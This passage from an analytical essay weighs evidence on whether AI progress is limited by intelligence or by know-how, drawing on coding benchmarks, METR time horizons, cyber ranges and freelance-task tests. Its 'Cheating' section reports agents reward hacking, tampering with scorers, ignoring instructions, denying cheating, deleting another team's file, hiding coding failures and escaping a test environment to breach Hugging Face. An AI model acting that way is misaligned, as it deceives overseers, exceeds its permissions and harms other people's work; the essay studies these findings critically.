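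A scaffold ties these parts together. It sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, returns the results, and selects what to keep when the context fills up. In 2024 a group at Princeton University introduced SWE-agent, a scaffold that gave models simple commands for viewing and editing files. When GPT-4 Turbo received a selection of files and had to write a fix in one attempt, it solved 1.3% of the problems in the full SWE-bench. With SWE-agent, the same model solved 12.5%, so the whole improvement came from the scaffold rather than from greater intelligence.

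Programmers now call this work context engineering and harness engineering. In *State of Play*, Böckeler (2026) describes how these practices took coding assistants from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. Böckeler also treats the harness as a safeguard that can stop an agent from breaking the rules of a system's design.

Elaborate scaffolds have since become less important. In 2025 the SWE-agent group released a version of about 100 lines that gives a model little more than a command line, and tested many models with it on SWE-bench Verified. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved about 22% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved about 74%. Both used the same scaffold, so most of the improvement must have come from the models. Some of it may not reflect greater ability, because the problems and their solutions are public and can end up in training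 data. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 partly for that reason.

### Practice in realistic environments

AI companies also moved reinforcement learning from contest questions to working software. A typical training environment contains a copy of a project from before somebody fixed a bug, the programs needed to run it, and tests that pass only after a good fix. The model may take a hundred steps before it gets a reward. Over many thousands of runs, it learns good programming habits, such as reproducing a bug before trying to fix it and reading the whole error message.

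This is know-how, but the kind that programmers share across workplaces. It doesn't include the fact that one particular company's billing system fails on the last day of February. Learning it can also improve a model's general reasoning. In *SWE-RL* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a Llama model on the public history of software projects, rewarding it for changes that resembled the ones people had made. The model also got better at mathematics and general language understanding, although the training included no mathematics. A second model, which learned from the same kind of material by imitation rather than by trial and reward, got worse on average at tasks outside its training. The first model's gains therefore belong partly under intelligence and partly under know-how.

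That fits poorly with Wang's sentence about what remains, which treats intelligence and know-how as separate things. If more training is the cheapest way to give a model know-how, and that training also makes the model more intelligent, then a company that follows his diagnosis will do much of what it did before. The main change would be in which tasks it trains on.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in this period is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length refers to how long a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most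 tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length. It then has a model attempt each task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to length. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is a number that sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in March 2025, and found that it completed tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time, which corresponds to a b of about 1. The curve then gives it a one-in-nine chance on an eight-hour task.

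| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | as of November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The last row comes from METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models had nearly exhausted the old suite of tasks, on which METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so the researchers built a suite of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that on METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

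From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026), which multiplied it by a little over three each year. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already put the recent pace at tenfold and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, a company can multiply it many times without a much larger budget, but not for long. METR's November figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

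The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind "27 hours" could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error isn't a remote possibility, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal's title also overstates the figure, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days.

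Time-horizon estimates are weakest for long tasks. Cotra (2026), who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* after joining METR, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that guess was much too conservative. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, only slightly above her January guess, though it was measured on different tasks.

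A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to work out how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours. The models of late 2024 had just passed through the easier range, so the progress since then is more impressive than the progress before it, even where the multiples are the same.

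### What the time horizons imply about the bottleneck

METR's tasks are self-contained. The agent and the human get the same instructions and generally the same tools, and neither knows the project beforehand. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do work that would take eight hours for a professional who knows the job well. So the tests remove most of the need for local knowledge and most problems with access. They come about as close as anyone has to measuring raw intelligence in software, though they also measure general software engineering habits.

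In these conditions, with very little know-how or plumbing to miss, o1 still failed half of the tasks that take a person 40 minutes. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, so plumbing may explain a little of the later improvement, but it can hardly explain a rise in task length from 40 minutes to 12 hours in just over a year. So the models themselves were still a bottleneck in December 2024, and Wang's date is too early for programming, even if acing the AIME was a sign of what was coming. This also makes the two years since then weaker evidence of how fast people can supply know-how and plumbing.

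Wang's claim about the present is better supported. A model that can complete a three-day programming task half the time, from written instructions alone, is intelligent enough for much of what programmers do. This supports the modest reading of his claim, that today's models are intelligent enough for most tasks, but not the idea that more intelligence would bring little, because newer, more intelligent models keep completing longer tasks.

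Models do worse on METR's more open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI that its own researchers might use, and according to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. Wang could say the models lack know-how, since METR's researchers have a feel for a useful test that they may never have written down. But the models could equally lack judgment, which many people would count as part of intelligence.

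### Is coding nearly solved?

Programmers spend much of their day on things other than writing code, so a high score on coding tasks doesn't measure how much more software people get. Two studies from 2026 examined how programmers' output changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. This is good evidence against the common suspicion that AI produces a lot of code that soon has to be removed. But developers who are told to double a number may reach it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A low rate of reversals is also a fairly weak guarantee of quality, because teams revert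 changes that visibly break something, while clumsy code can stay for years and slow down everyone who works on it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads, which indicate how many people use the software, didn't rise to match.

By Amdahl's law, if writing code became 2.8 times faster and the whole process became 1.3 times faster, then writing code originally took about 36% of the total time. Even if it took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because it uses the highest figure for coding activity and assumes that releases stayed about the same size, but it shows why another doubling in coding speed might disappoint a company that changes nothing else.

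This is what one would expect if Wang is right about the bottleneck. Once code is easy to produce, the main constraints are deciding what users need, reviewing changes, getting approval, connecting the new program to old ones and finding out whether anyone likes it. Much of that is know-how, plumbing and experimentation. Laycock (2026), in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, makes a similar point from experience. As chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, she was surprised that many excellent developers held back from coding agents. She attributes their caution to knowing that finished software may not work in production, with real users and real data.

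The same finding weakens Wang's claim that coding is nearly solved. The claim holds up well if coding means turning a clear description into a program that passes its tests. But people pay for software that works and that they want to use, and by that standard a 30% increase in releases is far from a solution. If he defines coding narrowly enough to call it nearly solved, then solving it shows much less about what AI can do for a whole profession.

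It is also unclear how much a more intelligent model would help with the remaining work. It probably wouldn't speed up a slow approval process, but it might speed up code review, because a reviewer's job is largely to notice what the author missed. Some of what now looks like organizational delay would disappear if companies trusted models to review each other's code, and they don't partly because models still make mistakes.

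OpenAI's own figures are useful because the company builds the agents, owns the code and controls access to its systems, so it has unusually few integration problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says coding agents perform unevenly in its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. That failure rate suggests that coding is not nearly solved, even at OpenAI.

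Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The estimates from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam had to infer those estimates from the models' scores on a separate index of capabilities, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, only a very large error would explain the whole difference.

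Across the two sets of OpenAI figures, the agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but they reach 80% only on tasks of around 16 minutes, roughly eight to 15 times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's clean tasks, the ratio was only about four. Shortening a task therefore improves the odds of success less in real work, which suggests that a good share of the failures have little to do with length. A vague request or a fact about the codebase that only two people know could ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a three-hour one. This supports Wang's view that know-how is the main shortage, though inference code is also difficult and some of the failures there may be failures of reasoning.

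swyx (2026) reaches the same diagnosis in *The Case for AI Systems Engineering*, which sorts the reasons why people can't use AI for a task. A task is intelligence-bound if the model would fail even with everything it needed, and context-bound if nobody has given it what the task requires. The work may also cost too much, or there may not be enough computing capacity to do all of it. swyx thinks intelligence is less and less often the reason, but offers the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as evidence, which doesn't show how often it is still the reason in everyday programming. The essay also cites an estimate that AI will add just 0.1% to American output in 2026, and finds the clearest gains inside AI companies and very small teams, which have the fewest old systems to connect to and the fewest people to ask for permission.

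### Is software a special case?

Coding might also be a poor guide to other work. Haidar (2026) argues in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed* that coding agents benefit from tools that programmers spent decades building to record, test and deploy their own work. A version control system such as Git stores every change to a program, who made it and usually why. Issue trackers hold the complaints that led to the changes. Automated tests describe what the program should do in a form a computer can check, and deployment tools can put a new version into use with one command.

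Nobody built any of this for AI, but nearly all the progress described so far relied on it. Researchers could make SWE-bench because programmers had recorded the bug, the fix and the test together. Models could practice on the same records through reinforcement learning, and agents could use the same command line as people. In Wang's terms, software had much of its know-how written down, its plumbing in place and its experiments running in seconds before the models arrived. Haidar contrasts this with fields whose work is harder to capture in digital systems, where AI-generated workflows can miss local and unwritten knowledge. He also thinks that some human interactions should stay central to the work, and that the people who use a process need the authority to define and change it.

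If he is right, the speed of progress in coding shows what intelligence achieves when the other inputs already exist. Wang's forecast for other fields depends on how quickly people can supply those inputs from scratch, and coding provides much less evidence about that.

One reply is that other domains are improving exponentially too. METR measured time horizons in several of them and found trends similar to software's, though at very different levels. In 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were dozens of times shorter than those for software. A field that starts far behind but doubles at the same rate lags by a fixed amount of time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is 50 times worse at something than at software would need about 20 months to reach software's current level. But METR could only include domains that already had benchmarks, so it left out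 the work that is hardest to record and score, which is the kind Haidar is worried about.

Wang's defenders can also point out that programmers took decades because they built their tools by hand, for their own convenience. Other professions now have a strong commercial reason to build theirs faster, and agents can help with the programming. An AI company can pay accountants or lawyers to write realistic tasks and the criteria for a good answer, which is work Wang knows well from Scale AI. If practice on software makes a model better at mathematics, as in Meta's experiment, each new field may need less practice material than the last.

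These replies work best where records already exist and someone can tell fairly soon whether a result is good. An accounting firm has years of files and finds out within months whether the auditors objected. A law firm has an archive of contracts, but the archive rarely shows which clauses were wise, because most contracts never end up in court, and digitizing more documents wouldn't change that. Software has the same problem with work that its tools don't record, such as choosing what to build, and AI has brought the smallest gains there.

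## What do the gains in cyber capabilities and AI agents show?

After coding, Wang turns to cyber and agentic capabilities. Models improved enormously at both during 2026, but that alone doesn't show what had been limiting them. If a model breaks into a test network that its predecessor couldn't, it might be more intelligent, or it might have better tools.

### How to tell which input was missing

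One way to find out what limits an AI system is to change one thing at a time. If a new model succeeds where an older one failed, with the same tools, information and budget, then the older model was the limit. If a model fails and then succeeds when given better tools, the tools were the limit. If it succeeds when given a good briefing instead, the limit was know-how.

More than one of these can be true of the same task. A weak swimmer might need fins to cross a bay that a strong swimmer can cross without them, so either fins or better fitness would get the weak swimmer across. So where better tools help, Wang's claim also requires that a smarter model would add little.

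Comparing two models also has a weakness, because they may differ in more than reasoning. The new model may have been trained on more text about computer networks or on more realistic exercises, or it may be better at interpreting images. If it succeeds where the old model failed, the limit was in the old model, but whether to call that limit intelligence is still open to argument.

The budget also has to stay the same, because an agent can accomplish more when its operator pays for more work. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published tests in April 2026 in which the same models completed more steps of a simulated attack as they used more tokens. Some of that extra work is thinking and some is trial and error, so it doesn't count purely as intelligence or as experimentation.

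### The hardest simulated network

The AI Security Institute runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The April range, called The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company and took 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both of the ranges the institute had at the time.

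The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberately planted way in and followed many practices that security experts recommend. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

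| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No person helped the models during these runs. But the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result doesn't show that somebody with the public version could break into a real company's network. In public use, the immediate limit on this ability is a restriction OpenAI imposes on purpose.

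These conditions make the test easier than a real attack, but they weaken the comparison between models much less. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still never succeeded, the head start wasn't enough, and the newer models supplied the rest. The change from no successes to success every time is also far too large to attribute to luck.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, makes a similar comparison on different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates were 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones. GPT-6 Astra's were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so a more capable model might still do work that today's models can't.

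The gains could reflect greater intelligence or more know-how about hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, by the time of its spring tests the institute already regarded skill at cyberattacks as largely a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. If that also holds for the Astra models, more specialized knowledge can't be the main explanation. However, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100% on an older benchmark of software vulnerabilities but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. This could mean that written know-how helped a great deal, since the model may have absorbed a lot about the older vulnerabilities from public write-ups. Or the newer vulnerabilities might simply be harder to exploit.

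Constantin also reports that the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. So the more capable models filled some of the gaps in plumbing and experimentation themselves. This supports Wang's forecast, which depends on those gaps closing quickly, but it counts against his diagnosis that raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck, because in this field a better model closed them. Networks are also an easy place to experiment, since a failed attempt takes only seconds and nobody in this test was watching for mistakes.

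OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute's results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, at "High".

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team that included Leiden University researchers designed it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an official US standard (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens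 the scheme. The attack did not affect any system in production.

The attack halved HAWK's key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker has to do, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes around 2^128 steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes around 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

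Claude took about 60 hours to develop and verify the attack, and the work cost roughly $100,000. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) adds that several agents worked together with limited guidance, and that people mainly contributed project management and computational checks, not expertise in cryptography. This is a clear case of a model with enough intelligence and written know-how to do original work in a technical field outside pure mathematics.

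The HAWK result doesn't show what earlier models lacked, because there is no older model in the same set-up to compare with. It also comes from a field very like mathematics, where the full design is public and a computer can check much of an attack. HAWK had survived years of expert review, but reviewers have found weaknesses in other candidates for the same standards, including one they broke completely in about an hour on a laptop. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also warns against treating Anthropic's two announcements that day as equals, because it considers them very different in quality. The other announcement was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

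Claude did need help from the researcher, whose prompts Anthropic published. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the prompts were the best part. In one, the researcher complains that models tend to treat such a problem as "impossible to solve so they don't try". In others, the researcher rejects easier targets and insists on something worth publishing.

This is hard to place on Wang's list. A research supervisor's sense of which problems are worth attempting is a kind of know-how, but the researcher didn't pass on any specialist knowledge. The prompts mostly told the model to aim higher and keep going. A person can type that in a few minutes, so it's hardly a serious bottleneck when someone is there to do it. It would matter more if nobody were there, as Wang expects when models do research on their own.

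### Freelance projects

An attempt to break into a network clearly succeeds or fails, whereas the success of much paid work depends on whether a client likes the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that work agents could do. Wang worked on the paper at Scale AI as one of its senior authors, so he has known for some time how far behind agents were outside mathematics and code.

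The index contains 240 projects, including architectural drawings, video production, games, product designs and data analysis. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to complete it and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

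An agent receives the project's brief and files and submits its own version of the work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Graders agreed with one another about 94% of the time, although agreement may have been easy because nearly all the submissions were bad.

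In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had a rate of about 21%. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with two scaffolds. It completed 1.7% of projects (about four) when it worked through a command line and 0.8% (about two) when it operated a computer through the screen. The success rate doubled with the command line, but the difference was only about two projects, and GPT-5 failed more than 98% of projects with either scaffold. The two versions were nearly level in a separate comparison that gave credit for getting closer to an acceptable result.

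Changing the model makes a bigger difference. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which are both very capable. Unless Fable 5.2 had much better tools, this is strong evidence against the idea that a more capable model now brings low returns. A company choosing between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 for this kind of work would care a lot about which one it used.

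The index also removes many of the obstacles on Wang's list. Each project's brief and files contain enough information to complete it, and the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team. Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects, and unresponsive colleagues or inaccessible folders can't explain those failures. Agents would presumably do worse on jobs with these obstacles, so the index probably overstates how much remote work they can do.

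Some of the remaining failures may well come from a lack of know-how. A designer learns over many years what makes a logo look amateurish, and a client's brief won't include that. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed grading checklists often didn't capture this knowledge either, so a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

But the failures they recorded in 2025 were often much cruder than that. After reviewing about 400 evaluations, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or empty files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. Someone with no experience in the trade could notice failures such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, or houses that changed their appearance from one picture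 to the next.

Mazeika and colleagues say many of the failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work and fix the mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at something or interacting with it. The agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualizations. These findings describe agents that failed at least 97% of the time, and the agents behind today's 59% may fail for subtler reasons. Still, the findings point to a problem that Wang's three categories don't cover well.

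### Seeing clearly and getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, contains 544 questions that are easy for people and that one would expect a capable model to get right, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with small changes.

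The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 out of 16. The same five models did this 86% of the time on average.

This is a very strict standard. The researchers sampled six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right. If c of the six are right, the chance is

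C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model with five right answers out of six gets 5/15, or one third. The score for the family is the product of the scores for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 is enough to reduce it from 100% to 33%.

The word "consistency" also covers two problems: missing the same questions on every try and giving answers that change between tries. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right every time. Its answers hardly varied, so it lost points mainly on a handful of questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Other models' answers varied more. Across all 18 models, each problem accounted for about half of the shortfall.

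A single person working without a calculator or other aids answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' scores on the exam as a whole. The exam also exaggerates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It therefore doesn't show that the best models have less common sense than a person.

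Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Most often, a model misjudged a position or direction in a picture or miscounted objects. People had the opposite pattern, doing best on visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic. Models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test from the same month, which contains 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer.

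Kelly and colleagues also varied how long each model reasoned before it answered, which comes close to changing only one thing at a time. When they raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on families of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% to 98%, but its score on visual families rose only from 67% to 70%.

Wang could take this as support, since it shows that something other than reasoning is holding the model back. But counting mugs requires neither know-how from a trade nor an experiment, so a lack of those isn't the obstacle. The problem might be plumbing if one thinks of vision as a connection to the world. The exam allowed no tools, and a model that could enlarge part of an image would probably do somewhat better. However, most of a model's ability to interpret an image is inside the trained network, so an engineer at a customer's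 office can't fix the problem by giving the model access to another database.

The gap on the visual families may not last long. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. If other companies can do the same, Wang's prediction that the remaining gaps will close soon looks more plausible, but his explanation does not, because the improvement came with a new model from OpenAI.

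Small error rates matter most in long jobs. An agent that has a 98% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 50-step job only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). The perfect record of GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy shows that agents can avoid this problem when they get feedback. An agent can see when an attack fails and try something else. But if it can't see that a door is in the wrong place on a floor plan, it will treat the plan as finished, and the error will reach the client.

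### Cheating

An agent can also produce a bad result by finding a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a known hazard of training by trial and reward, because a model rewarded by a checker can learn whatever satisfies the checker.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often this happens. It puts agents through 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

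GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 5.5 in the freelance results but was no more honest, though a 4.1% cheating rate left little room for improvement.

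Cheating also makes the cyber results harder to interpret. In July the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 22 models on a public cyber benchmark. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and four models cheated more under some of the instructions. Zero Energy is less exposed to this problem because it was new, so no solution had been published.

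Honesty is different from know-how. A lack of know-how may explain why the agent deleted a shared file, since a new employee also has to learn which files belong to whom. But Kouremetis's models ignored explicit instructions, and no gap in their knowledge explains that. Nor does a lack of intelligence, since finding a loophole can take plenty of it. InternetUA mentions an extreme example from July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

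For an employer, cheating has much the same effect as incompetence. If half of an agent's reports of success might be false, somebody has to check all of them, which takes up much of the time the agent saved. This bottleneck gets worse as agents take on longer jobs, because long jobs are harder to check.

### A smarter model that many people liked less

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, five days before Wang's essay. By many measures it was a large advance. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests how efficiently an AI learns new skills, and it needed 64% fewer actions than the human baseline on the public games. These figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese article mostly about early testers' dislike of the model. One tester, Theo Browne, called it OpenAI's worst model release ever, but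 praised its code review, its computer use and some of its original solutions. Another, Matt Shumer, found it basically unusable.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains the disappointment by saying that the model has very high intelligence but very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and it often goes beyond the task it was given. He finds it highly useful when he can set up the situation so that no wisdom is needed.

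This is almost the reverse of the cyber comparison, because the model became more intelligent but many users got less out of it. Some of that may be because people had learned to write instructions that suited older models. Testers' first impressions are also a small and noisy sample, and other people did like the model. But if Mowshowitz is even partly right, a model can be the bottleneck for reasons other than its intelligence.

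He also describes a mood in which people feel they mostly have enough artificial intelligence and "could go for some artificial wisdom". That is close to the first half of Wang's central sentence, but the second half doesn't describe what these users were missing. Even if judging what somebody wants counts as know-how, the same users had found earlier models better at it, although those models had no more information about them.

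The evidence on Astra's honesty is also mixed. It had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but Mowshowitz worries that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that is what the user meant. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests, but does not say what it was compared with. These claims can all be true, because an agent that doesn't tamper with the scoring may still make its work sound better than it is.

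Wang could broaden "know-how" to include looking carefully, reporting honestly and understanding what people want, but then the word would cover almost anything that models get wrong. If he counted these as parts of intelligence instead, intelligence would still be a bottleneck. The choice makes little difference to how soon the gaps will close, which depends on whether AI companies can train them away. When Astra came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that there was more work to do on making the models nice to work with, and said this would be a priority for the next releases.

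## Does the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis show that models are intelligent enough?

Critics found GPT-6.2 Astra bad at working out what a user wants, but this is rarely a problem in pure mathematics, the field Wang's best evidence comes from. The statement to be proved is written down, and an argument either proves it or doesn't.

### What the hypothesis states

A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they get rarer further along. An exact rule determines whether a number is prime, yet the gaps between primes look erratic, as MoveTheNeedle.news explains in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians have long had a formula, li(x), that gives roughly the number of primes up to x. The Riemann Hypothesis limits how far this estimate can stray from the true count, π(x). In one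 equivalent form, for every x of at least 2,657,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at that point is at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the count.

Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function,

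ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Apart from some "trivial" cases, each point where the function equals zero adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the real part of that point determines how fast the ripple grows. Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly one half, which keeps every ripple growing no faster than about √x. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that this is the best possible control over how far the count can stray.

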